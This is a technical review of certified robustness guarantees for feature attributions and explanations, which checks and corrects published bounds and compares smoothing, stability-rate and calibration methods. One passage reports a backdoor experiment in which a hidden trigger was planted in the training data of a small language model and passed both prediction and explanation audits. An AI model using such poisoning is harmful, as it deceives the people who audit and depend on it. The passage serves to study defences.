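Sampling error is too small to be the problem here. The certificate requires an estimate of only one length, T, rather than of every pixel's score, and Wang and Kong use 100,000 noisy copies to estimate it. They calculate that 99% of the estimates fall in an interval about 0.0001 wide for digits and CIFAR-10, and about 0.001 wide for ImageNet.

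To test the bounds on digits, they attacked each image 20 times, which gave 200,000 attacked images for each combination of radius and budget. None of the attacked attributions fell below the bound. The attack was a version of the one by Ghorbani and colleagues with a Euclidean budget. Over 200 steps, it tried to reduce the overlap of the top 100 pixels, not the cosine that the certificate covers. They ran no attacks on ImageNet because, they said, attribution attacks don't scale to images of that size.

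These attacks are evidence about the digit networks, but only weak evidence about the theorem. If smoothed attributions on digits rarely turn by more than 40 degrees, an attack will never break a 60-degree bound, whether or not its proof is correct.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and Kong also plot the gap between the bound and the cosine after an attack, but only for the 200 of 10,000 test images with the smallest gaps at each combination of radius and budget. They conclude from these small gaps that the bound is tight. Selecting these images makes sense for checking whether the bound ever fails, because any failures would be among them. But it can't show that the bound is tight for a typical image, since the other 98% had larger gaps.

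Even without a certificate, smoothed saliency maps and smoothed integrated gradients both resisted attacks better than the raw versions on networks with ordinary training, as measured by top-K overlap and Kendall's rank correlation. On networks that already had robust training, smoothing made little difference and sometimes made the ranks less stable. Wang and Kong point out that earlier work found a clearer benefit because it measured change by Euclidean distance.

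### Bounds above the possible maximum

Several of the published values can't be right even if one accepts the formula. The average of many vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so ‖h‖ can't exceed M. Without overlap, a is 2M, and T is largest when ‖h‖ equals M:

T ≤ M / √(M² + 4M²) = 1/√5 = 0.447

With 4.5% overlap, the limit rises to 0.464, and the published bounds are 0.506, 0.591 and 0.639, all above it. Of the 39 values that Wang and Kong report for digits, 17 are above the limit for their radius and budget (own calculation).

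The M used in the calculation was most likely not a valid upper bound. To get 0.639 from the formula, the smoothed attribution would have to be 1.59 times as long as M. Wang and Kong describe integrated gradients as well bounded because of completeness, and a bound taken from the sum of the scores could be too small. A mistake in the volumes would also produce impossible values.

The published ImageNet bounds also vary oddly with the budget. The balls have practically no overlap at any tested setting, so V_U/V_S is always 2 and T shouldn't depend on the budget. Yet at a radius of 3.5, the bounds are 0.303, 0.250 and 0.205 for budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2. The formula could give these values only if M or the set of images changed with the budget.

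Wang and Kong also invert the formula to calculate the largest budget for which the cosine stays above a chosen value. For digits, with a radius of 3.5 and a cosine of 0.9, they report budgets between 0.40 and 0.42. With a valid ceiling, the formula gives at most 0.077 (own calculation). Attacks at the budgets they report for a cosine of 0.8 left the cosine above 0.8. At a radius of 1, for example, it was 0.85 with ordinary training, and 0.82 and 0.88 with the two kinds of robust training. The attributions seem fairly stable in practice, but the certificate doesn't prove that they are.

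Their smallest radius for a given cosine has the same problem. They report that a cosine of 0.9 at a budget of 0.5 requires a radius of 74.6 on ImageNet, and comment that such an extreme radius makes ImageNet hard to defend. But the formula requires a radius of at least 315 (own calculation), which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.81 per colour value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

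### The wrong worst case

The formula is also wrong. As with the 2023 bounds, the attribution rotates most when the perturbed vector is tangent to the ball of attributions it can reach, not when the attribution moves perpendicular to its original direction.

The mistake is in the last line of a minimization. Let θ be the angle between the movement and h. Wang and Kong correctly differentiate the cosine with respect to θ and set the result to zero. The solution of their equation is cos θ = −a/‖h‖, which is the tangent, but they give it as cos θ = 0, a movement at right angles. The correct guarantee is therefore the 2023 formula, with a as the limit on the movement:

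cosine ≥ √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) if a < ‖h‖, and nothing otherwise.

| a as a multiple of ‖h‖ | Published formula | Correct lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | −1 |

The two bounds hardly differ for small movements. Once a exceeds ‖h‖, the correct bound rules out nothing, but the published bound stays positive however large the ceiling is.

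A network with two neurons is enough for a counterexample. Let the score be f(z) = −M·|z₁|, where z₁ is the first input value. Except at the kink at z₁ = 0, the saliency map has length M and points along the z₁ axis toward zero. Suppose the map is smoothed over a ball of radius r around each of two inputs, one at z₁ = −r and the other at z₁ = +r. The balls lie entirely on opposite sides of zero, so the smoothed maps are exact opposites and their cosine is −1, but the formula guarantees at least 0.447.

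These two balls only touch, and Wang and Kong require some overlap. Moving the inputs closer together, to z₁ = −s and z₁ = +s with 0 < s < r, makes the balls overlap but doesn't change the result. Part of each average cancels, which shortens both smoothed maps, but V_U shrinks by the same factor, so a remains exactly 2‖h‖. The formula still gives 0.447, and the cosine is still −1 for every such s (own calculation).

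The error also occurs for maps without negative scores. Suppose every attribution in one ball is (M, 0) and every attribution in the other is (0, M). Their cosine is then 0, but the formula again guarantees 0.447.

Nobody appears to have published a correction. Anani and colleagues cite the 2024 guarantee among earlier bounds on the similarity of whole maps but don't comment on the proof. Wang's April 2024 doctoral thesis, *Towards robust explainability of deep neural networks against attribution attacks*, also deals with worst-case deviations, and its abstract mentions no revision of any bound.

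### What the corrected guarantee requires

The corrected guarantee excludes something only if a is smaller than ‖h‖. Since ‖h‖ is at most M, this requires V_U/V_S to be below 1, so the balls must have more than half of their volume in common. By the bell-curve approximation, that means

r > 0.74 · √d · ε

For a budget of 0.5, the radius has to exceed 10.4 for digits and 144 for ImageNet photographs (own calculation). The largest radius in Wang and Kong's tables of bounds is 3.5, so none of those bounds is informative after the correction. At that radius, the budget would have to be below 0.17 for digits and 0.012 for photographs. A budget of 0.012 lets an attacker change nine colour values by one brightness level each.

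The standard deviation of the noise per pixel, r/√d, has to be at least 0.74 times the budget, whatever the size of the image. For a budget of 0.5, that is at least 0.37, which is a lot of noise for an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

All this assumes the best case, in which every noisy copy has the same attribution and ‖h‖ equals M. If ‖h‖ is half of M, the balls must overlap by more than 75%, and the radius for digits rises to 22. If M is 1,000 times ‖h‖, they must overlap by more than 99.95%.

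Relaxing the condition requires either a smaller ceiling on the attributions' length or more information about them than their greatest length. To see why, suppose the attributions in the crescent that the ball leaves have length M and point along h, while those in the crescent it enters have length M and point the opposite way. The shared region supplies the rest of h. The new average then has component ‖h‖ − a along the old direction, so it points backwards when a exceeds ‖h‖ (own calculation).

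### Scaling every map to length 1

One way to get a smaller ceiling is to divide each noisy copy's attribution by its own length before averaging. Every vector in the average then has length 1, so M is 1 for any network, and nobody has to prove a Lipschitz constant. (If a copy's gradient is zero it has no direction, but one can count it as a zero vector.)

Dividing by the largest score made the certificates of Levine and colleagues uninformative because they had to establish the order of pixels one pair at a time. Cosine similarity is computed over the whole map, so a single dominant pixel does not weaken this guarantee as long as it dominates in most of the noisy copies.

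The drawback is that ‖h‖ now measures how much the copies' attributions agree. Their average has length 1 if they all point in the same direction, and it is shorter if they disagree, because they partly cancel. ‖h‖² equals the average cosine between the attributions of two independently drawn copies, so an average cosine of 0.25 gives ‖h‖ = 0.5.

Scaling therefore replaces a ratio that may be useless because no one can prove a tight enough ceiling with one that anyone can measure. Suppose all maps have a length of about 1 and point in roughly the same direction, but the best provable ceiling is 1,000. The guarantee then requires almost complete overlap without scaling, but only a little more than one half with it.

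Scaling can also make things worse. If half of the copies have a map of length 10 and the other half have one of length 0.1 pointing the opposite way, the plain average has length 4.95. With a ceiling of 10, ‖h‖/M is 0.495, so the plain average can have a useful guarantee. After scaling, the two halves cancel exactly and no direction is left to certify (own calculation). The example is plausible because a network that is very sure of its answer can have a nearly flat output. Its gradient is then very short and can point almost anywhere, but scaling gives it the same weight as all the others.

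On the four-pixel image, scaling changes only the units, because both possible saliency maps have the same length. With noise of 0.1, ‖h‖ is 0.82. For a perturbation of 0.02, a is 0.16, and the corrected guarantee is a cosine of at least 0.981. The true worst case is 0.994 (own calculation). So such a certificate can be quite tight if the noisy copies agree and the perturbation is small compared with the noise.

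### Feature-Space Smoothing

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the same scaling to image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. They scale the features to length 1, average them over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and prove a lower bound on a cosine. The formula for the bound does not contain M.

Their proof avoids the geometry of moving arrows by reducing the problem to a single number. Let f(x) be the features of the clean image. Each noisy copy gets a score between 0 and 1:

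S = (1 + cosine between the copy's features and f(x)) / 2

Let Ŝ be the average score over the noise. For an average like this, the theorem behind the certificates of Levine and colleagues applies, and a perturbation of length ε can lower Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) by at most ε/σ. Because the features have length 1, the average cosine equals the inner product of the averaged features with f(x). The averaged features of the altered image can't be longer than 1, so dividing by their length can only raise a positive value. The result is

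cosine ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is greater than ε/σ. Unlike the formula of 2024, this one is sound.

However, Wang and Kong compare two smoothed attributions, while Xia and colleagues compare the smoothed features of the altered image with the unsmoothed features of the clean one. With no perturbation, their bound equals the average cosine between noisy and clean features, so it can't exceed that average however small the budget is. On the four-pixel image, applying their formula to saliency maps with noise of 0.1 and a budget of 0.02 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.59, but the true worst case is 0.78 (own calculation).

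The method also works for smoothed attributions if one compares the copies with their own average direction instead of the clean map. The average cosine is then ‖h‖, and Ŝ becomes (1 + ‖h‖)/2. The table gives the largest budget, as a multiple of σ, at which each method still guarantees a positive cosine (own calculation).

| ‖h‖ after scaling | Average cosine between two copies | Corrected ball argument | Method of Xia and colleagues |
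|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.20σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.91σ | 1.04σ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |

The method of Xia and colleagues gives an informative guarantee at larger budgets than the ball argument does, especially if the copies agree well. For small budgets, the ball argument gives a much higher bound. If ‖h‖ is 0.5 and the budget is a tenth of the noise, it guarantees a cosine of 0.987, while the method of Xia and colleagues guarantees only 0.43. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the higher value.

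The method of Xia and colleagues would have helped with the trivial center-smoothing bounds that Wang and Kong got for digits. At the smallest budget, at least 84% of the noisy maps probably had a cosine of 0.88 or more with one central map. If the rest had a cosine of at least 0 with it, ‖h‖ after scaling was at least 0.74. When the budget equals the noise, the method then guarantees a cosine of at least 0.10, while the ball argument guarantees nothing. If ‖h‖ was 0.9, the guarantee would be 0.48 (own calculation). Both guarantees are weak, but they are informative even for maps without negative scores, whose cosine can't be below 0.

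### Making the noisy copies agree

The results for encoders show how much depends on this agreement. Xia and colleagues tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Ordinary encoders do poorly under noise, so the researchers added what they call a booster, a small network in front of the encoder that removes noise from the image and another behind it that corrects the features. The encoder stays unchanged. The table shows results for noise of 0.5, and the certified radius is the largest perturbation for which the cosine provably stays at 0.5 or above.

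| Encoder | Cosine above 0.5 guaranteed at ε = 0.25, without booster | With booster | Average certified radius, without booster | With booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.6% of images | 94.3% | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 5.6% | 98.1% | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.1% | 74.0% | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Scaling alone thus removes M from the formula, but the guaranteed cosine rarely reaches 0.5, even for a budget of 0.25, which is enough to change about 4,000 colour values by one level each. For CLIP, the average radius corresponds to an average cosine between noisy and clean features of roughly 0.62 without the booster and 0.89 with it (own calculation).

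More noise doesn't always increase the radius. Without the booster, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the average radius from 0.118 to 0.101 for CLIP and from 0.068 to 0.009 for EVA-CLIP. Stronger noise makes the budget smaller in relative terms, but it also makes the copies less consistent with each other. With the booster, the radius grew for all three encoders.

The certified radii are probably slightly too large. Xia and colleagues insert the estimated score into the formula, and they mention a margin for sampling error only for the older method they compare with theirs. For 10,000 copies, a margin at 95% confidence would lower the score by about 0.012 and the average radius for CLIP with the booster from 0.455 to about 0.40 (own calculation). This correction is small, and it doesn't grow with the number of pixels, because the certificate needs only one average.

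Attacks suggest that the true limits are much wider than the certified ones. For CLIP with the booster, the certificate covers 0.8% of the images at a budget of 0.75. The stronger of two attacks, with full access to the encoder and the booster, pushed no image below a cosine of 0.5 at a budget of 1. At a budget of 4, 58.2% of the images stayed at or above 0.5, and at 8 only 5.4% did.

One could place a denoiser in front of a classifier to stabilize its attributions too, but the gradient would pass through the denoiser. The attribution map would then describe the two networks combined, which may use different pixels from the classifier alone.

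### From a cosine to the order of pixels

A high cosine can still leave the order of the top pixels open, and Xia and colleagues work out how high it has to be to preserve a ranking. They do it for captions, where the system picks the text whose features are most similar to those of the image. The same geometry applies to pixels. If z is an attribution scaled to length 1, pixel i provably stays ahead of pixel j when the guaranteed cosine exceeds

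√( 1 − (zᵢ − zⱼ)² / 2 )

In the smoothed map of the four-pixel image, the third pixel ranks highest and the first pixel ranks second. Certifying that order requires a guaranteed cosine of 0.995. The corrected ball argument gives only 0.981, so it can't certify the order, even though no perturbation within the budget swaps the two pixels (own calculation).

The requirement gets much stricter as the number of pixels grows, because each score becomes a smaller part of the whole vector. If one value in an ImageNet map is ten times the typical score and another is five times, the cosine must exceed 0.99996 to prove that the first stays larger than the second (own calculation).

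Similar captions cause the same difficulty. On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP with the booster found a correct caption for 56.1% of the images without noise or attack. With noise of 0.5, the certificate covered 26.8% at a budget of zero and 3.6% at a budget of 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the low figures to competing captions that lie very close together, so even a small rotation of the features can change which one ranks first.

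## 2023 to 2026: from all perturbations to most of them

Many explanations mark a set of features as enough for the prediction, without ranking them. In an image, the set might be the most important quarter of the patches. One can test this by hiding the other patches, then revealing some of them and checking whether the prediction changes.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) describes a vision transformer that classified a photograph as a goldfish with 98.7% confidence. Given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, it still predicted "goldfish" with 95.9% confidence. Revealing one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

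An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if adding any set of up to r further features leaves the prediction unchanged. Later work calls this hard stability. A second version starts from the full image and requires the prediction to stay the same when up to r of the unmarked features are hidden.

This guarantee differs from the earlier ones because the explanation stays fixed and only the prediction may change. In the four-pixel image, suppose the explanation marks only the first pixel and hidden pixels count as black. The score is then 1.53, and revealing more pixels can only raise it, so the prediction stays "cat" and the explanation is stable at every radius. But dimming the first pixel by 0.02 still moves the top rank to the second pixel, so stability in this sense doesn't limit how much an attribution can change.

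### A radius with a fixed maximum

Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches. If an explanation marks 16 of them, there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, ways to reveal some of the others. Multiplicative Smoothing avoids checking them. It replaces the classifier by its average over randomly masked copies of the input, in which each feature stays visible with probability λ. The proof is short:

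- Revealing r more features changes a masked copy only if at least one of them is visible in that copy.
- This happens in at most a share λr of the copies.
- Class scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average score of any class changes by at most λr.

The smoothed classifier therefore has a Lipschitz constant of λ with respect to the number of features revealed. In the worst case, the top class loses λr while the runner-up gains λr, so the prediction is safe up to

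r = (top score − second score) / 2λ

The gap between the two scores can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). A radius below 1 certifies nothing, because features can only be revealed whole. The table gives the number of additional features the formula covers for two values of λ (own calculation).

| Gap between the top two scores | λ = 1/4 | λ = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
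| 0.4 | none | 1 |

With λ at 1/2, the guarantee covers at most one feature, even with a perfect gap. Lowering λ raises this maximum but also hides more of the image. With 16 marked patches, a masked copy shows four of them on average when λ is 1/4 and two when it is 1/8, so the gap tends to shrink as λ falls.

This sets another limit that holds for every λ (own calculation). Let C be the class that the model assigns to a completely hidden image. If the explanation has k marked features, at most a share λk of the copies show any of them. The other copies are blank, and on those the model can't favour another class over C. If the prediction is not C, the gap is therefore at most λk, and the radius is at most k/2. An explanation of 16 patches can then be certified for at most 8 of the other 48. An explanation with a single feature can't be certified at all, even if it is stable at every radius,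 like the first pixel of the four-pixel image.

Unlike most smoothing certificates, this one has no sampling error. Xue and colleagues derive all the masking decisions in a copy from one shared random number, so only 64 different masks can occur. Each feature is still visible with probability λ, which is all the proof requires, and 64 runs of the model give the exact average.

The certificates are far more cautious than attacks suggest they need to be. Xue and colleagues searched for harmful changes on 250 images, and the radii at which they found none often covered up to half of the input, or 32 patches. The formula can't certify more than four patches when λ is 1/8. It uses only the gap, so its guarantee must hold even for a model that changes its answer whenever any of the new features is visible.

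Smoothing also lowers accuracy. Xue and colleagues found that masking reduced accuracy most for ResNet50, an older convolutional network, and less for the vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa. They described the overall loss as small. Two years later, a paper with two of the same authors described the loss at small λ as significant. The two assessments may differ partly because Xue and colleagues had first retrained each network on masked inputs.

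### Counting the perturbations that do no harm

That later paper is by Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. Instead of asking whether every addition is harmless, they ask how many are. The stability rate of an explanation at radius r is

τᵣ = P(the prediction stays the same after revealing a random set of up to r further features)

where every set of up to r features is equally likely. They call this soft stability. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

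Their Stability Certification Algorithm estimates the rate by trial:

- Draw a number of features between 0 and r, giving each number a weight equal to how many sets of that size exist.
- Reveal that many unmarked features, chosen at random.
- Check whether the model still gives the same answer.
- Repeat this N times and take the share of trials in which it does.

The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

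N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, the formula gives 150 trials, the number that Jin and colleagues use. An error of 0.01 would take about 15,000. The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the image, because the algorithm estimates a single share, whereas the top-K certificates of 2019 had to estimate a score for every pixel. The method also needs no smoothing, so the guarantee applies to the original model.

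Jin and colleagues tested it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and on 10,653 short texts from Twitter, with each patch or token treated as a feature. Each explanation marked the top quarter of the features. On images, they obtained useful guarantees at radii far beyond the maximum for Multiplicative Smoothing. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on masked inputs, and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than a random selection of patches. On texts, the methods differed less, and the older certificates were competitive at small radii when λ was 1/8.

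On their blog, DebugML, the researchers describe the new guarantees as "orders of magnitude greater" than existing ones. But the comparison plots two different quantities on one axis, and much of the improvement arises because the new guarantee is weaker. For Multiplicative Smoothing, it plots the share of images on which no addition of up to r features can change the smoothed model's answer. For soft stability, it plots the share of additions that leave the original model's answer unchanged. If every image had exactly one patch, among the 147 unmarked ones, whose addition changed the answer, a perfect hard certificate would score 0 at a radius of 1, while the stability rate would be 0.99 (own calculation).

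### A little smoothing

Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or more, generally raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They tested the smoothing with randomly chosen explanations on 200 images and 200 texts. On images, the stability rate rose most for the two ResNets. It rose more for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer, and the effect was strongest at small radii. These values of λ are too large for useful hard certificates, because such certificates can cover only one feature at λ = 0.5 and none above it.

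To explain the effect, they write the model's score as a sum of terms, each of which counts only when all of its features are visible. For the four-pixel image, with a, b, c and d equal to 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, the score is

1.53a + 1.50b − 1.50ab + 0.20c + 0.10d

A term with t features survives random masking only if all t stay visible, so smoothing multiplies it by λᵗ. At λ = 0.5, the first term shrinks to 0.765 and the two-feature joint term to −0.375. Smoothing therefore weakens interactions between features more than it weakens their separate effects.

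From this, Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the stability rate. Q is a weighted sum of the sizes of the terms that new features can switch on, and γ is the score's distance from the decision boundary. The rate is at least 1 − Q/γ without smoothing and at least 1 − λQ/γ with it. If Q/γ is 0.4, a λ of 0.5 raises the guarantee from 0.6 to 0.8. If Q/γ is 3, the same λ leaves both bounds negative, which is uninformative because a rate can't be below 0. Q can easily be that large because it sums terms over a huge number of sets.

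The theorem also keeps γ fixed, although smoothing usually changes it. For example, if the difference between two class scores is a sum of one number per visible feature, smoothing multiplies the distance from the boundary and every possible change by the same λ, so the predictions and the stability rate stay the same (own calculation). The experiments are better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

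### The one patch that matters

The obvious objection to soft stability is that an adversary doesn't choose perturbations at random. Cullen and colleagues make the general point that a defender has to prevent every successful attack, while an attacker needs only one.

If one patch among 147 is harmful, the stability rate at a radius of 1 is 147/148, because adding no patches also counts as an addition. The chance that 150 random trials all miss the harmful patch is 36%. Jin and colleagues' algorithm has a version for hard stability that requires every trial to succeed. If all 150 trials succeed, it establishes at 90% confidence that at most 1.5% of the additions are harmful. At a radius of 3 there are 529,544 possible additions, so about 8,000 could still be harmful (own calculations).

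Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may not be enough where the stakes are high. But they argue that hard guarantees are worse in practice. On their conference poster, they call such guarantees "too conservative to be useful" because the guarantees soon become vacuous as the radius grows.

For small radii, though, a third option is to check every perturbation. At a radius of 1, this takes 147 runs of the model, fewer than the 150 random trials, and the answer is exact. Xue and colleagues did this in one experiment to compare kinds of smoothing. At a radius of 2, it takes 10,878 runs for 196 patches and 1,176 for 64 patches (own calculation). This is also the largest radius that Multiplicative Smoothing can certify with λ at 1/4. The exhaustive check is slower than running 64 masked copies, but it applies to the original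 model and does not reduce its accuracy. Sampling becomes necessary at a radius of about 3, where the number of combinations passes half a million.

Whether random sampling is good enough depends on who decides what to reveal. If a doctor looks at some extra context around a marked region, a high stability rate is relevant, although the doctor would probably reveal neighbouring patches rather than scattered ones. In a legal dispute over a model's decision, the other side could search for a patch that overturns the explanation, and could find one even if the stability rate is 0.99.

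### High rates that carry little information

A stability rate can also be uninformative because the random additions are too easy. The definition makes all sets of up to r features equally likely, and there are far more medium-sized sets than small ones. With 147 unmarked patches and a radius of 100, nearly every draw reveals between 60 and 90 patches, typically about 74. The rate at a radius of 100 is therefore almost identical to the rate at 147, where any set of unmarked patches can be added (own calculation).

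An explanation may withstand these large additions more easily than small ones, because an image with most of its patches visible looks much like the original. If an explanation failed whenever someone revealed one to ten more patches, but held when they revealed more than ten, its stability rate at a radius of 100 would be almost exactly 1. Hard stability can't improve as the radius grows, because a failure at a small radius also counts as a failure at every larger one.

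Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that measures the rate separately for each number of added features and takes the lowest. In the imagined case, this would give 0. It requires more trials, but it prevents the many large sets from obscuring the results for the small ones.

A high rate also needs to be compared with a baseline. A model that always gives the same answer has a rate of 1 for every explanation, and so does an explanation that marks the entire image. The random selections in the experiments provide a chance level. If they reach 0.90 on some model, a rate of 0.92 for LIME mostly reflects the model. The small differences on texts suggest that this is a concern there.

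The definition doesn't require the marked features to produce the original prediction either. If the model classifies the full photograph as a turtle and the marked patches as a coral reef, the explanation is stable as long as the prediction remains "coral reef". Xue and colleagues check separately for agreement with the original prediction, which they call consistency.

### Regions tested by queries

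Random trials can also estimate how much an input can change before its explanation stops being valid. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest w such that the explanation of one input still works for every input whose features each differ from the original by at most w. An explanation works if its fidelity (how well it predicts the model's output) stays above a threshold, which is 0.75 in most of their experiments.

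The algorithm proposes a region and queries the model at many points inside it. If all of them pass, it tries a larger region, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. The simplest strategy picks the points uniformly at random. An adaptive strategy concentrates its queries around points where the fidelity was low, which works better when there are thousands of features.

For the simplest strategy, the probability of missing the region's lowest fidelity by more than a margin ε is at most

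exp(−Q · F)

where Q is the number of queries and F is the share of the region with a fidelity within ε of the lowest. If F is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 queries almost certainly find a point that bad. If F is 1 in a million, the formula allows a 99% chance of missing it (own calculation). F is also unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled points. A rare failure that the queries missed is missing from that estimate as well.

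Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on an artificial model with ten features, for which the correct w is known to be 0.1. After 10,000 queries, the simple and adaptive strategies both returned 0.100, but a third strategy averaged 0.117, so some of its regions were too large. They warn that reported widths may differ from the true ones and vary from run to run.

On ImageNet, the regions were around 0.00001 wide for LIME and a few millionths wide for SHAP. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a region this small contains no other image that an ordinary file could store. The same is true of the linear pieces that Lee and colleagues measured in 2019.

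The regions were more useful for a credit dataset with 23 features. Dhurandhar and colleagues computed new LIME explanations for people inside and outside the regions. These shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation inside the regions and 77% outside, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.61 respectively. So the regions identify people with similar explanations, but most of that similarity was also present outside them. Reusing explanations within regions also saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have needed for the whole dataset.

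### Calibrating on earlier cases

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, use conformal prediction, a way of turning past measurements into a guarantee about the next one. For each input in a calibration set, they divide the change in explanation between the input and its sampled neighbours by the change in the input. From these ratios they derive an upper limit that should hold for a new input with a chosen probability. With 99 calibration inputs, the 90th smallest ratio is a valid limit at 90% (own example).

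This requires no Lipschitz constant and no attribution ceiling, so it can't become trivial in the way the smoothing bounds of 2024 did. But it limits only the change between an input and its sampled neighbours, and the worst change nearby may be larger. Suppose the attribution of an ImageNet photograph changes in only one of 150,528 directions. A random neighbour lies mostly in the other directions, so the measured ratio is typically around 1/388 of the steepest slope (own calculation), while an attacker could follow the steep direction.

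The guarantee also requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Shakhovska and colleagues extend the guarantee to limited changes in the data, and their system is meant to abstain when the changes are larger.

The experiments mostly track a simpler quantity, the drift of a model's overall attribution profile from a reference profile, with 0.20 as the limit. One model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model adapted to predict how widely Telegram messages would be forwarded. Its drift stayed at or above the limit regardless of the amount of training data, so its explanations didn't qualify.

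They also planted a hidden trigger in the training data. With 20% of one class poisoned, attacks with the trigger succeeded 99% of the time. The guarantee on predictions, calibrated on clean messages, hardly changed. An audit of the explanations on clean messages also missed the trigger, as one would expect, because integrated gradients scores only the words present in a message.

In a similar attack on a simpler, linear model, the drift did rise, from 0.10 to 0.18, as the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Shakhovska and colleagues present this as evidence that the explanation reflects the attack when accuracy doesn't. The trend supports them, but 0.18 is still below the limit of 0.20, so a pass-or-fail check at that limit would have passed the compromised model.

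### What a valid certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates for labels may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate doesn't establish that the prediction is correct, or that nobody has tampered with the input. An altered image can have its own certificate, which then guarantees that small corrections won't restore the right answer. Publishing the radius can also help attackers, because they can skip searching within it.

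Likewise, a certificate for the attribution of a poisoned model would guarantee that a misleading map stays misleading. The reversed guarantee of Levine and colleagues also assumes that any tampering stayed within the budget, which a certificate cannot establish.

Cullen and colleagues also object that a radius has little meaning without context. A radius of 2 might include all the other examples in a dataset or none of them. With marked patches, a radius of 2 covers 3.1% of the image in Xue and colleagues' experiments and 1.0% in Jin and colleagues', because the patches differ in size. A guarantee about revealing a few patches also doesn't cover a slight change to every pixel.

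They accept the reply that even a limited certificate can improve security, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. That worry applies more strongly to a probabilistic guarantee, which covers only most cases.

### Averaging over inputs instead of perturbations

A probabilistic guarantee can still cover the worst perturbation if it averages over inputs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give such a guarantee for predicted labels. They run a compute-intensive smoothing certificate on a few hundred ordinary inputs and use the results to calibrate a faster rule, which approves a new input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy is high enough. Even if an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every input, the rule approves an input with a flipped label in at most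 5% of cases on average.

| Guarantee | Perturbations | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative Smoothing | all | each one |
| Soft stability | a measured share | each one |
| Query-based trust regions | all, unless the queries missed a failure | each one |
| Conformal limit on explanations | sampled neighbours | a chosen share |
| Cheap rule of Zargarbashi and colleagues | all | all but 5% on average |

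For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.14, the rule reduced the number of model runs needed to certify an image from 1,950 to one. Choosing the label takes another 50 runs in both cases. The rule approved 56.1% of the images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. The permitted 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the rule approves 56.1% of them, up to 8.9% of the approvals could be false (own calculation).

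Because the 5% limit applies to the average over all inputs, the rule could also meet it while wrongly approving every input in a class that makes up 1% of the total. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed the limit for rare classes.

This guarantee also becomes empty at larger budgets. To allow for an attacker, the calibration has to meet a stricter target than 5%. With noise of 0.5, the target is 2.7% at a budget of 0.14 and only 0.08% at a budget of 0.75. The formula also counts the unseen input as one failure, so with 500 calibration inputs the rate can't fall below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. At a budget of 0.75, the rule can therefore meet the target only by approving nothing, and avoiding this would take about 1,200 calibration inputs (own calculation). A variant that runs the model 20,000 times on each calibration input does work at this budget. With a vision transformer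 it approves 38.9% of the images, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

The same calibration could work for explanations, because the proof requires only a sound certificate that accepts or rejects each input. For instance, the certificate could check whether the cosine between two smoothed attributions provably stays above 0.9. Calibration would greatly reduce the computation needed for repeated certification, since smoothed attributions take thousands of gradient computations per image. But if the certificate is trivial and rejects every input, every approval by the calibrated rule counts as an error, so the rule can approve at most 5% of inputs on average.

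## Guarantees for single pixels, features and circuits, up to 2026

Most certificates give one number for a whole explanation, such as a cosine similarity or a top-K overlap. Anani and colleagues object that users can't tell from one number which pixels are stable, that it can't be displayed as an image, and that a few unstable pixels can ruin the bound for all the others. Their 2025 method gives each pixel its own guarantee.

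### A yes-or-no question for each pixel

The method counts the top K% of an attribution's pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, much as Sparsified SmoothGrad does. It then works as follows:

- Add bell-curve noise to the image, compute the attribution and mark every pixel as important or unimportant.
- Repeat this for 100 noisy copies and count each pixel's marks.
- Certify a pixel if the counts show that it gets the same mark in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise abstain.

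The guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

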